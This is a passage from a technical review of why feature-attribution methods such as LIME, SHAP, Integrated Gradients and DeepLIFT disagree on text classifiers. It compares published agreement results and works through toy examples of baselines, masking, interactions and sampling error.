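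The table gives their results for models trained in the ordinary way, with no attempt to raise agreement. Unlike Neely and colleagues, they averaged over all six pairs of methods, including the two related ones. The second column of figures excludes those.

| Dataset | BiLSTM, tau | BiLSTM, tau without related pairs | BiLSTM, Pearson's r | DistilBERT, tau | DistilBERT, Pearson's r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
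| SUBJ | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| SST | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| TREC | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| IMDb | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

On the BiLSTM, DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP had a tau and an r of 1.00 on every dataset, so one of the two methods was redundant. Their perfect score inflates the average. Every comparison of DeepLIFT with another method is also repeated with Deep-SHAP, so the six pairs contain only three different comparisons.

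On TREC, for example, the six values of tau are 1.00 for DeepLIFT with Deep-SHAP, 0.66 for Integrated Gradients with Grad-SHAP, and 0.12, 0.12, 0.15 and 0.15 for the other four pairs. Their mean is 0.37, although no two unrelated methods had a tau above 0.15. Including related pairs would also have raised the averages in the earlier study by Neely and colleagues, from 0.43 to 0.50 for the BiLSTM and from 0.11 to 0.19 for DistilBERT.

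The two methods should agree perfectly if both use the same single baseline. But on DistilBERT their tau was only 0.16 to 0.28, so a shared baseline can't fully explain the perfect agreement unless the settings differed between the two models. In the study by Neely and colleagues, the same pair scored between 0.58 and 0.87 on the BiLSTM and between 0.45 and 0.60 on DistilBERT, so even closely related methods do not have a fixed level of agreement.

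There is a larger discrepancy between the two studies' results for the same methods and datasets. For the four pairs of unrelated methods that both studies measured on the BiLSTM, Neely and colleagues' values average 0.84 on SST and 0.72 on IMDb, while Jukić and colleagues' average 0.33 and 0.29. On DistilBERT the two studies are much closer, with 0.05 and 0.10 on SST and about 0.13 each on IMDb.

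Both groups started from Jain and Wallace's network and data splits, but they initialised the network with different pretrained word embeddings. Neely and colleagues also stopped training early and excluded reviews of more than 240 tokens, whereas Jukić and colleagues measured agreement on complete test sets after the last epoch, the final pass through the training data. Any of these differences might affect agreement, and neither study isolates the effect of one. Seemingly minor changes in training may more than halve agreement, so it would be unwise to quote 0.43 as typical for BiLSTMs.

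### Agreement on the top tokens of news texts

Krishna and colleagues measured agreement on the top 11 tokens and over the whole text. Their classifier was an LSTM that sorted news texts from AG News into four topics with 91% accuracy. They applied LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad to all 7,600 test texts.

Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, so typically at most one of the top 11 tokens had the same position in both explanations. Random rankings would average about 0.02. Krishna and colleagues describe this as disagreement in over 90% of the top features. That description is easy to misread, because two methods can choose the same 11 tokens and still have zero rank agreement if they order them differently.

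Feature agreement was higher. It was 0.61 for the gradient and gradient times input, which means the two methods shared between six and seven tokens out of 11. Random rankings would share fewer than three. Krishna and colleagues cite this pair as an example of relatively good agreement, but in their tests on records of criminal defendants, the same two methods were among the pairs that consistently disagreed strongly. Two methods that agree well on one kind of data therefore may not agree well on another.

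Over all tokens, LIME's Spearman rank correlation with the other methods was between 0.4 and 0.6, while KernelSHAP's was between 0.2 and 0.4. The gradient-based methods correlated more strongly with one another. Integrated Gradients had the weakest correlations within that group, but it was still closer to the other gradient-based methods than to LIME or KernelSHAP.

If the scores were normally distributed, LIME's range of 0.4 to 0.6 would correspond to a Kendall's tau of about 0.27 to 0.42. LIME's average tau with the other saliency methods on Neely and colleagues' BiLSTM was 0.35, so the two studies' results for LIME are roughly consistent, even though they used different datasets and mostly different methods.

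### Sentence scores in text summarisation

Aswani and Shetty (2024), in *Explainable News Summarization*, measured disagreement on larger Transformers that generate text. They applied BART to BBC articles from the XSum dataset and PEGASUS to articles from the CNN/*Daily Mail* dataset. For 500 articles from each dataset, they explained the generated summary with attention, DeepLIFT, LIME and Grad-SHAP, then combined the token scores into one score per article sentence.

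On XSum, attention and DeepLIFT had a Spearman correlation of 0.64, the highest of any pair. The correlation was only 0.10 between attention and LIME, and 0.15 between LIME and Grad-SHAP. On the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, the highest correlation was 0.44, between attention and Grad-SHAP, followed by 0.38 between attention and DeepLIFT. The correlation between LIME and Grad-SHAP was again low, at 0.17.

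These levels aren't directly comparable with those for classifiers. A summary consists of many generated words instead of one class, and adding up token scores within a sentence may cancel out some of the differences between methods. But the results show that strong disagreement also occurs beyond small classifiers.

Aswani and Shetty found lower agreement on the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, which average 760 words, than on the XSum articles, which average 431. They attribute the difference to longer and more complex texts. Part of their evidence is that feature agreement between attention and DeepLIFT at k = 11 was 0.60 on the longer articles and 0.75 on the shorter ones. But if a sentence has about 20 words, random rankings would score roughly 0.29 on the longer articles and 0.51 on the shorter ones, so chance alone could produce a drop of this size. The fall in Spearman correlation from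 0.64 to 0.38 is better evidence of lower agreement, because random rankings have an expected correlation of zero at any text length. However, different models processed the two sets of articles, so the cause could be PEGASUS rather than text length.

### Which patterns recur

The best-supported pattern is that saliency methods agree less on DistilBERT than on the BiLSTM. It appears in both studies that tested the two architectures, on all seven of their datasets and with both tau and Pearson's r. However, both studies used DistilBERT as their only Transformer, so others may not score as low. DistilBERT also has more layers than the BiLSTM, uses attention in each of them, and is pretrained on a large body of text. The effects of these differences can't be separated using the studies' measurements.

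Related methods also tend to agree more than unrelated ones. This holds for Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP in both studies that compared them, and for the gradient-based methods on AG News.

A less expected result is that attention and DeepLIFT agreed more on DistilBERT than any other pair of unrelated methods, with an average of 0.22 over Neely and colleagues' five datasets. Aswani and Shetty also found that this pair agreed most on XSum, with a different Transformer and a different task. On the BiLSTM, however, the pair's average was 0.21, well below that of most pairs of saliency methods.

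LIME's agreement with other saliency methods varies by model and dataset. It was the method that agreed least with the others on the summarisation models, but on AG News it agreed with them better than KernelSHAP did. On DistilBERT, its average tau with the other methods was 0.11, the same as the overall average.

Other patterns have each appeared in only one study. The large gap between single texts and sentence pairs was found with a BiLSTM, but Jain and Wallace did not find it when they compared attention with gradients. Their tau on the sentence pairs of SNLI was 0.36 to 0.42, about the same as on single texts. The lower agreement on longer articles has little support from results on classifiers. IMDb reviews are many times longer than SST-2 sentences, yet Neely and colleagues found nearly identical average agreement on the two datasets with both models.

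## Why the methods themselves give different answers

Saliency methods can correlate poorly even when each is calculated correctly. Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements to choices built into the methods' definitions: what replaces an absent word, which baseline the text is compared with, which path leads from the baseline to the text, which altered texts count as its neighbourhood, and which rule passes a score back through the layers of a network. They argue that every saliency method makes such choices, often implicitly, so users rarely see them.

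### A saturated score reverses the order

Take the text "superb, wonderful cast", let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be 1 if the three words are present, and let the positive score be

f = min(1, x₁ + x₂) + 0.1x₃

Either adjective alone raises the score by 1, and the other then adds nothing. "Cast" always adds 0.1, so the full text scores 1.1.

At the full text, x₁ + x₂ = 2, where the first term is flat, so the gradient is (0, 0, 0.1). Leave-one-out gives the same scores, because deleting either "superb" or "wonderful" still leaves the other. Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline of zeros, and at point α on its path, x₁ + x₂ = 2α. The derivative for each adjective is 1 up to α = 0.5 and 0 after that, so it averages 0.5, giving scores of (0.5, 0.5, 0.1).

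"Cast" ranks first in two of the explanations and last in the third, and each explanation is correct by its own definition. "Cast" is the only word whose removal on its own changes the score, but the adjectives account for 1 of the 1.1 points between the text's score and that of an empty text. It would be wrong to conclude from the gradient that the adjectives are irrelevant, because deleting both lowers the score to 0.1.

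### How the methods divide an interaction

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) formally defines disagreement in a way that separates two of these choices. Two explanations of the same kind, such as two lists of scores for single features, disagree if and only if they differ because of masking (how a method fills in absent features) or because of how the methods treat interactions.

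Their analysis uses functional decomposition, which writes a model as a constant, plus an effect of each feature alone, plus an effect of each pair, and so on:

f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

Let v(S) be the score when only the words in S are present. The interaction of two words is v(both) − v(first) − v(second) + v(neither). For "not" and "bad" in the earlier formula f = 2a + 3bc, it is 3 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 3. For "superb" and "wonderful", it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, because together they add one point less than the sum of their separate effects.

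Herbinger and colleagues distinguish three ways to treat interactions between words. A pure effect is the change in the model's output when a word is added to an empty text, so it includes none of the word's interactions with other words. A full effect is the change when the word is removed from the complete text, so it includes the whole of each interaction the word is part of. A partial effect is the Shapley value, which splits an interaction among m words equally, with 1/m going to each.

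| Effect | "enjoyable", "not", "bad" | "superb", "wonderful", "cast" |
|---|---|---|
| Pure (keep only this word) | (2, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0.1) |
| Partial (Shapley value) | (2, 1.5, 1.5) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.1) |
| Full (leave-one-out) | (2, 3, 3) | (0, 0, 0.1) |

Herbinger and colleagues prove that when two such explanations use the same masking, the difference between a feature's two scores is a weighted sum of the interactions that involve the feature. "Enjoyable" and "cast" have no interactions, so each word has the same score in every row. *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping* extends this kind of result to groups of features, where interactions between the groups cause the disagreement.

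The definition doesn't list gradient methods, so it doesn't directly cover a conflict between the gradient and SmoothGrad on a text classifier. It also excludes sampling error, which can make two runs of one method differ.

Integrated Gradients splits the 3 points of "not bad" equally because its path is straight. If the path instead added "not" completely before adding "bad", the derivative for "not" would be 0 the whole time that word was changing, and "bad" would get all 3 points. Adding the words in the opposite order would give all 3 to "not". As Sarpong and Commey point out, the total is the same on every path between the same two endpoints, so completeness can't show which division is right.

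### LIME can disagree with itself

LIME doesn't give words a fixed share of an interaction. In the first section, its explanation of f = 2a + 3bc moved from (2, 1.5, 1.5) with a very wide kernel to (2, 3, 3) with a very narrow one. A simple weighting rule shows where the order changes. If each missing word multiplies a shortened text's weight by w, the fitted coefficients are

(2, 3/(1 + w), 3/(1 + w))

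A very wide kernel corresponds to w = 1 and a very narrow one to w close to 0. All three words tie at w = 0.5, so "enjoyable" ranks first for any larger w and last for any smaller one. Two people could therefore use LIME on the same prediction and report opposite rankings.

For real texts, LIME's standard software weights each shortened text based on its cosine similarity to the original, so the reversal would occur at a different point. But it has the same cause, and collecting more samples doesn't remove it.

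### Each method fits the model in a different neighbourhood

LIME openly fits a linear model to the classifier. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that seven other methods do so implicitly. Each of the eight finds the linear model g that minimises an expected loss:

g* = argmin over g of E[loss(f, g, x, ξ)]

Here x is the input and ξ is a random alteration of x, whose distribution defines the neighbourhood. The loss compares either the scores of f and g or their gradients.

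| Method | Neighbourhood | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Gaussian noise on the input, shrinking to zero | Gradients |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise of a fixed size | Gradients |
| C-LIME (a LIME variant for continuous inputs) | Gaussian noise of a fixed size | Scores |
| Gradient times input | Input multiplied by factors close to 1 | Gradients |
| Integrated Gradients | Input multiplied by factors from 0 to 1 | Gradients |
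| Leave-one-out | Masks that single out one feature | Scores |
| LIME | Random deletions, with more weight near the original | Scores |
| KernelSHAP | Random deletions, with Shapley weights | Scores |

This explains the reversal in "superb, wonderful cast". Close to the full text, the first term of f is flat, so a linear model with a slope of 0 for both adjectives fits perfectly. But half of the neighbourhood that Integrated Gradients uses lies below the saturation point, where both slopes are 1.

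Han and colleagues also prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any linear model can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation fits its own neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least d. They prove this by finding an input on which the explanation fits badly and building a neighbourhood that contains it.

For f = 2a + 3bc and the eight deletion patterns, d is 0.75 if the loss is the absolute error. The linear model with coefficients (2, 3, 3) and a constant of −3 is exactly right for the full text and all single deletions. But it predicts −3 for the empty text, which scores 0, and −1 for "enjoyable" alone, which scores 2. The model with coefficients (2, 1.5, 1.5) and a constant of −0.75 is wrong by exactly 0.75 on every pattern. Which model is the better approximation depends on which shortened texts we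 care about.

The theorem guarantees that a bad neighbourhood exists, but not that another well-known method uses it. It also doesn't predict how low the correlation between two methods will be, and it gives no useful guarantee for a linear classifier, where d is 0. The framework doesn't cover DeepLIFT.

Han and colleagues' experiments support the account for tabular data. In a network that predicted life expectancy from 20 features, the gradient and SmoothGrad gave similar explanations, while LIME, KernelSHAP, leave-one-out, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input formed another group. On AG News texts, however, Krishna and colleagues found Integrated Gradients closer to the other gradient-based methods than to LIME or KernelSHAP. The neighbourhoods in the table therefore don't reliably predict which methods will agree on text.

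### Conflict without interactions

Many of the differences above disappear if a model has no interactions, but some remain. Han and colleagues show that for a linear model the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return the weights, while the other five methods return each weight times the input value. Suppose a classifier adds 0.5 to the score for each occurrence of "good" and 0.8 for each "funny", and a review contains "good" three times and "funny" once. The gradient with respect to the counts is (0.5, 0.8), so "funny" ranks first. Gradient times input gives (1.5, 0.8), which ranks "good" first. The examples with present and absent words don't show this difference because every input there equals 1.

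The choice of baseline can also make explanations disagree in a linear model. In a classifier that applies the same weights to each token's embedding and sums the results, three tokens might score (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) against a baseline of zero vectors. If the baseline is instead a padding token whose embedding contributes 0.3, each score drops by 0.3, giving (0.2, −0.5, −0.2). The Pearson correlation between the two explanations is 1 because they differ only by a constant, but the token with the largest absolute score is now the second instead of the first, and the third token's score has changed from positive to negative.

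Correlated features matter when the masking takes them into account. Marginal masking replaces an absent feature with values from the data, regardless of the features that remain. Conditional masking uses only values that are likely given the remaining features. Herbinger and colleagues illustrate the difference with

f = 3X₁X₂ + X₃ + 2X₄

where X₃ is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and X₄ equals X₃ plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. X₄ doesn't interact with anything. Under marginal masking its pure effect is 2x₄. Under conditional masking it is 2x₄ plus the expected value of X₃ given x₄, because seeing X₄ also reveals something about X₃. At x₄ = 1 that expected value is 0.76, so X₄ scores 2 in one explanation and 2.76 in the other.

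The methods can disagree more sharply on words that always occur together, such as "Hong" and "Kong". Suppose both words are rare and never occur apart, and a classifier adds 2 points for "Hong" and ignores "Kong". With a baseline of absent words, leave-one-out and the Shapley value both give 2 for "Hong" and 0 for "Kong", or (2, 0). With conditional masking, either word implies the other, so v is 2 when at least one is present. The Shapley values are then (1, 1), but leave-one-out gives (0, 0) because the filler restores whichever word is missing. Conditional masking has created an interaction of −2 between the words, although the classifier itself has none.

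Researchers disagree about whether "Kong" should get any credit. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum reject conditional masking because it confuses association with causation, while Aas, Jullum and Løland object to marginal masking because it tests the model on combinations that never occur. The first objection seems stronger for faithfulness in the sense used here, since this classifier doesn't use "Kong". The second matters more when the classifier's output on impossible texts is erratic.

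Words that contribute additively to the raw score can also interact when software explains the probability instead. Suppose two words each add 4 to a raw score of 0, and the logistic function turns the total into a probability. If the methods explain the raw score, they all give each word 4. But the probability is 0.5 with neither word, 0.982 with one and 0.9997 with both. If the methods explain the probability, leave-one-out gives each word 0.018, while the Shapley value gives each 0.25.

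### What the impossibility theorem shows

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a user can infer from a feature's score how the model's output would respond to changes in that feature near its current value. Sarpong and Commey cite a theorem from the paper as proof that disagreement is mathematically unavoidable, but the paper does not prove that.

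The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output on the input minus its output on a baseline, which may be an average over several inputs. A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and exact Shapley values meet both conditions, but the gradient does not.

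The feature must also be able to take any value in an interval around its present value, and the baseline must assign some probability to values in that interval that lie outside the range of changes the user cares about. The set of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size generally satisfy this condition.

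Suppose a user wants to tell models whose output rises with the feature from models whose output falls, using only the scores. Let sensitivity be the test's lowest probability of recognising a rising model, and specificity its lowest probability of recognising a falling one. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, so no test based on these scores has a better guarantee than random guessing. With one feature and one baseline point x′, for example, completeness fixes the score at f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the outputs at two distant points. The function can rise or fall at x without changing that difference.

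In the models that the proof constructs, every complete and linear method gives the feature in question the same score, but that score doesn't reveal the model's local behaviour. The theorem therefore gives a reason to distrust agreement between methods, but it doesn't explain why they disagree.

The result doesn't rule out every saliency method for every purpose, since Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the gradient can reliably detect whether the output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change. The result also describes the worst case over all models in the set, so it could be too pessimistic for networks trained on real data. When Bilodeau and colleagues tested such networks on tables and images, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were still close to random guessing, but they did not test text. The entries of an embedding satisfy the condition on intervals, but words that are merely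 present or absent don't.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. Users can't learn anything definite about a model from an explanation of a single prediction without also assuming that the model is simple or robust.

### Removing a word from a text

Unlike a table, a sentence has no obvious place for a missing value. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* compares five ways to remove a token from the input of a BERT or RoBERTa classifier: deleting it, replacing it with a mask token, setting its embedding to zero, blocking the model's attention to it, or averaging the predictions over replacements from a language model.

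These operations aren't equivalent. Cutting out a token shifts the positions of later tokens, while blocking attention to it doesn't. Cutting "not" from "not bad" leaves "bad", a natural text with the opposite meaning. Replacing "not" using a language model might give "too bad", "pretty bad" or "not bad" again, and the classifier would score each differently. Averaging over replacements is more than ten times slower than the other operations, even with only ten replacements per text.

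Deletion often leaves a text unlike any in the classifier's training data. LIME's default procedure for text chooses the number of words to delete uniformly at random, so the average sample is missing about half the words. The classifier's output on such a fragment may reflect how unusual the fragment is as much as which words are missing. This problem affects methods that delete many words at once more than it affects leave-one-out, so such a method can disagree with leave-one-out even if both use the same mask token.

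The same study provides some evidence that removing words affects a classifier's output partly because the resulting text is unfamiliar. It compared ordinary classifiers with classifiers that had also been trained on texts with hidden words. For short sentences from film reviews, it tried every permitted set of words to find the one whose removal most lowered the predicted class's probability. The drop averaged 56 percentage points in the ordinary classifiers and 49 in those with the additional training. That training may also have changed what the classifiers rely on, so the 7-point difference can't be attributed to unfamiliarity alone.

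A single method can give different explanations depending on how it removes parts of the input. In *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) covered parts of radar images and recorded how a flood detector's predictions changed. Different patch shapes and replacement values led to ambiguous and sometimes contradictory explanations. For text, the equivalent of choosing a patch shape would be choosing whether to remove word pieces, whole words or phrases.

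### From an embedding to one number

Gradient-based methods, unlike deletion methods, require choosing how to reduce a vector of derivatives to one score per token. The study of removal operations summed the derivatives of the predicted probability without first multiplying them by the embedding. That sum depends on the coordinate system of the embedding space, which is arbitrary.

The two tokens from the first section have derivatives (3, −3) and (1, 1). These sum to 0 and 2, so the plain sum ranks the second token first. If we rotate all embeddings by 45 degrees and adjust the next layer to undo the rotation, the classifier still gives the same output for every text. But the derivatives become (4.2, 0) and (0, 1.4), so the plain sum now ranks the first token first. The rotation doesn't change the length of each vector or the sum after multiplication by the embedding. We may therefore learn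 nothing about the classifier from a disagreement that involves the plain sum.

Another difficulty is that the path Integrated Gradients takes from the baseline passes through many points between embeddings that correspond to no word. Training puts few constraints on the classifier's gradient at these points. Han and colleagues conclude that none of their eight methods is suitable for discrete inputs in general, since some need continuous changes and the others only switch features on and off.

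### Sampling error

LIME and the sampled versions of SHAP also give different answers from one run to the next, because each run uses a limited number of random deletions. Burger and colleagues explained the predictions of BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT using LIME with 1,000 to 7,000 samples, and compared the results with explanations from the default 5,000. The average similarity was 84% and 82% on two collections of shorter texts, and 71.5% on film reviews.

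The instability declined as the number of samples grew, but for film reviews, small changes in that number still had large effects below about 4,000 samples. Burger and colleagues do not settle what causes the instability, but drawing a new random set of deletions would be enough to cause some of it. Longer texts have more words whose importance must be estimated from the same number of samples, which is consistent with the lower similarity on film reviews.

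Taking more samples reduces the random error but takes longer. When Shapley values are estimated from random orders of the tokens, the variance is inversely proportional to the number of orders, so halving the typical error takes four times as many. In the study of removal operations, LIME took 2.5 hours on 500 long texts because it ran BERT about 1,000 times per text, while the gradient took 2.5 minutes. At the default of 5,000 samples, LIME would take roughly 12 hours.

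### How much the baseline explains

In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) tested saliency methods on artificial data with known effects. The outcome was the sum of 12 features' separate effects, plus noise. They trained 200 networks for each setting and calculated the Pearson correlation between each feature's true effect and the score each method gave it across 1,000 test cases.

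The gradient and SmoothGrad failed this test, and for some categorical features their correlations were negative. When a feature's effect is linear, its gradient is the same in every case, so the score can't track a contribution that varies from case to case. Gradient times input did well with linear effects but worse with others. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT had consistently high correlations when the baseline was the average of each feature, as did the methods that approximate Shapley values. Standardising the features, so that zero was also their average, removed most of the differences between methods other than the plain gradients.

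Koenen and Wright conclude that disagreement is "mainly caused by different baselines". Their simulation results are consistent with this, because they measured how each feature's scores correlate across cases. In an additive model, changing the baseline shifts all of a feature's scores by the same amount. This leaves the correlation unchanged but can reorder the features within one case, so the high correlations in the simulation are compatible with the conflicting rankings that users see.

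The simulations show that baselines alone can produce disagreement, but not how much of the disagreement on text classifiers is due to baselines, so calling them the main cause goes too far. The simulated data was designed without interactions or correlated features, which are two of the other possible causes, and the networks had only dense layers.

Koenen and Wright ran a further experiment in which only 10 of 20 features affected the outcome, and checked whether each method's ten highest absolute scores belonged to those features. With linear effects, the gradient and SmoothGrad, which had been among the worst methods in the earlier experiment, separated the relevant features from the others almost perfectly. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT with an average baseline did worse, probably in part because they give a relevant feature a score near zero when its value is close to its average.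 Gradient times input did poorly again, and the methods that approximate Shapley values did well again.

### Telling a difference of definition from an error

The simplest check for sampling noise is to run the same method twice with different random seeds and compare the two results using the same measure that is used to compare methods. If two runs of LIME have a Kendall's tau of only 0.6, a tau of 0.5 between LIME and Integrated Gradients is weak evidence that the two methods' definitions conflict. Taking more samples should make the two LIME runs agree more closely. Any remaining conflict with Integrated Gradients has another cause.

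For Integrated Gradients, checking completeness can reveal that an approximation uses too few points. In "superb, wonderful cast", evaluating the gradient only at the full text gives scores of (0, 0, 0.1), which add up to 0.1 instead of 1.1. The same check can't detect sampling error in KernelSHAP, which forces its scores to have the right total however few samples it uses.

On short texts, researchers can compare the methods without sampling. A text of 12 tokens, for example, has 4,096 deletion patterns, fewer than LIME's default number of samples, so they can run the classifier on every pattern and calculate the exact Shapley values, leave-one-out scores and LIME coefficients. Since all three then use the same replacement for missing words, they differ only because each method weights the patterns differently. The difference between KernelSHAP's usual output and the exact Shapley values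 is sampling error.

Testing the methods on a linear classifier with known weights can expose mistakes in the software. With a zero baseline and the raw score as output, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, leave-one-out and the Shapley value should all return each weight times its input. If they don't, the programs probably differ in a setting such as the baseline, the output being explained or how they reduce embeddings to single scores. On the real classifier, aligning these settings one at a time is best, because a jump in agreement after one change identifies a setting that was responsible for the disagreement.

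## How the model and the text affect disagreement

Neely and colleagues compared Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT on film-review sentences. The two methods agreed closely on a BiLSTM but hardly at all on DistilBERT. Their definitions did not change, so the difference must come from the classifiers.

Disagreement also depends on the text, even with a single model. For example, with the formula f = 2a + 3bc, the gradient, leave-one-out, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value all give "enjoyable" a score of 2 and "bad" a score of 0 for the text "enjoyable, bad". They disagree when the text also contains "not". GRANITE, a method from Herbinger and colleagues, uses this variation by searching for regions of the input space where explanations agree.

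*An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023) ranked pairs of methods by the straight-line distance between their scores. For most pairs, the rank hardly varied between models trained on the same dataset but changed between datasets. No pair disagreed strongly on every task and measure.

### Entangled hidden representations

In some networks, the hidden representations of a text's tokens are so alike that each reflects the whole text more than its own token. This is called representation entanglement. One measure of it is conicity, the average cosine similarity between each representation and their mean. Conicity is 1 if all the representations point in the same direction, and about 0.22 if there are 20 of equal length, all at right angles to one another.

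Entanglement is a problem for attention weights. If all the hidden representations of a text were identical, their weighted average would be the same whatever the weights, so the weights couldn't explain the prediction. Jain and Wallace found that attention correlated poorly with gradients and suspected that entanglement was the cause. The correlation was higher with their encoder that doesn't mix tokens, which is consistent with that explanation.

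Jukić and colleagues extend the hypothesis to saliency methods. They suggest that gradient and propagation methods may be unable to separate the importance of individual tokens when they trace a prediction back through entangled representations. The chain rule shows what tracing back involves. With eᵢ for the embedding of token i and hₜ for the hidden representation at position t,

∂f/∂eᵢ = Σₜ (∂f/∂hₜ) · (∂hₜ/∂eᵢ)

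If each representation depends only on its own token, only one term of the sum is nonzero. In an entangled network, every position can contribute to every token's score. The gradient is still the exact derivative, however many terms are nonzero.

Entanglement also doesn't have to make methods disagree. Suppose that every hidden representation is the sum of all the embeddings, and that the decoder is linear. Conicity is then 1, the maximum, but gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT with a zero baseline all return the same scores because the whole model is linear. Entanglement can only cause disagreement if the network also mixes the tokens nonlinearly, so that they interact. Real encoders do this, but then the interactions might cause the disagreement, and the similarity of the representations might only be a side effect of them.

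The comparison between architectures doesn't clearly favour the hypothesis either. Jukić and colleagues describe entanglement as a problem of recurrent models such as the BiLSTM, but saliency methods agree less on DistilBERT, a Transformer. They report no conicity values that would show which model is more entangled. Their main evidence for the hypothesis is that agreement usually rose when they penalised entanglement during training, although the penalty may also change other properties of the model. They also expect higher agreement on tasks such as machine translation, where the hidden representations have to preserve information about individual tokens, but they did not test this.

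### Easy, ambiguous and hard texts

Jukić and colleagues also asked whether agreement depends on how easily a model learns a text. They used dataset cartography, a technique that Swayamdipta and colleagues introduced in 2020. It records the probability the model assigns to a text's correct class after each epoch. The mean of these probabilities is the text's confidence, and their spread is its variability.

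Easy texts have high confidence and low variability. Hard texts have low confidence and low variability, because the model keeps misclassifying them. Ambiguous texts have high variability and a confidence near the decision threshold. Another statistic, closeness, is p(1 − p), where p is the confidence. For a text with probabilities of 0.3, 0.7, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 over five epochs, p is 0.5 and closeness is 0.25, its maximum. For an easy text whose p is 0.96, closeness is about 0.04.

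To compare agreement, Jukić and colleagues used a simpler rule, counting a text as easy if the model classified it correctly after all five epochs, ambiguous if after two or three, and hard if after none. The table gives the average Pearson correlation over all pairs of methods in models without the entanglement penalty. The last two columns repeat the averages for all texts.

| Dataset | Easy | Ambiguous | Hard | All texts, DistilBERT | All texts, BiLSTM |
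|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUBJ | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| SST | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| TREC | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| IMDb | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.72 |

Agreement was higher on ambiguous texts than on easy ones in all four datasets, the opposite of what Jukić and colleagues had expected. They don't say which model they used to compare the three groups of texts, but it was almost certainly DistilBERT. DistilBERT's average agreement across all texts is slightly higher than the average reported for easy texts, as it should be if most texts are easy. The BiLSTM's averages are higher than those of all three groups, so no mixture of the groups could produce them. The finding therefore applies to the architecture with low agreement and may not hold for the BiLSTM.

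Agreement was lower on hard texts than on ambiguous ones in all four datasets, so it doesn't simply rise with difficulty. The size of the gap is uncertain. Jukić and colleagues tested whether their training penalty raised agreement within each group, but not whether the groups differ. If the groups come from the test sets, some must be small, because TREC has only 486 test questions and DistilBERT classified over 90% of them correctly. Still, the gap was in the same direction on all four datasets, averaged over five training runs, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

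### Is the model too flat around easy texts?

Jukić and colleagues suggest that an easy text contains a lot of evidence for the same class, so small edits hardly affect the prediction. The text then lies in a flat region, where gradients reveal little about which words matter. The saturated score of "superb, wonderful cast" is a similar case. They suggest that an ambiguous text contains evidence for both classes, so a small edit could change the predicted class, which would give the methods a clearer signal.

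They tested the idea with two statistics on the vector that represents the whole text. One is the norm (overall size) of this vector's gradient with respect to the input embeddings, which is small where the representation is flat. The other is the distance from this vector to the nearest other text's vector. Confidence had an average correlation of −0.39 with the gradient norm and −0.53 with the distance, so texts that the model classifies confidently tend to lie in flat, crowded regions. Closeness had stronger correlations, averaging 0.52 with the gradient norm and 0.72 with the distance over the four datasets.

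None of these correlations between properties of texts involves agreement. Jukić and colleagues show that easy texts have lower agreement and that confident texts lie in flatter regions, but they don't report whether agreement is lower in flatter regions. A correlation of −0.39 is too weak to show whether it is, because it leaves 85% of the variance in gradient norm unexplained. Flatness and agreement could be unrelated even if both are related to confidence.

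Flatness alone doesn't explain lower agreement, because halving every score would leave the Pearson correlation between two methods unchanged. Flatness lowers the correlation only if it shrinks the part of the scores that the methods share more than the part specific to each. As a rough model, suppose that each method's scores are a shared signal with variance S plus independent noise with variance N, so that their correlation is S/(S + N). The average correlations of about 0.30 for easy texts and 0.44 for ambiguous ones would then imply S/N ratios of 0.43 and 0.79, so the variance of the shared signal, relative to that of the noise, would have to be almost twice as large on ambiguous texts.

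It's also unclear why flatness should affect these methods so much. All four (DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients, Deep-SHAP and Grad-SHAP) compare the text with a baseline, and none relies only on the gradient at the text itself.

Jukić and colleagues' own results are the strongest evidence against the flatness explanation. With one of their two training penalties, the correlation between confidence and gradient norm nearly disappeared, but ambiguous texts still had higher agreement than easy ones in every dataset. Something other than flatness probably contributes to the difference in agreement.

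*XALIGN* (2026), a visualisation tool for comparing explanations of tabular data, suggests nearly the opposite. Its case studies suggest that disagreement between SHAP variants and LIME may come from regions with interactions, unstable behaviour or few data points, but they did not measure this. By that reasoning, agreement should be highest for easy texts in dense, smooth regions. The two accounts concern different methods and data.

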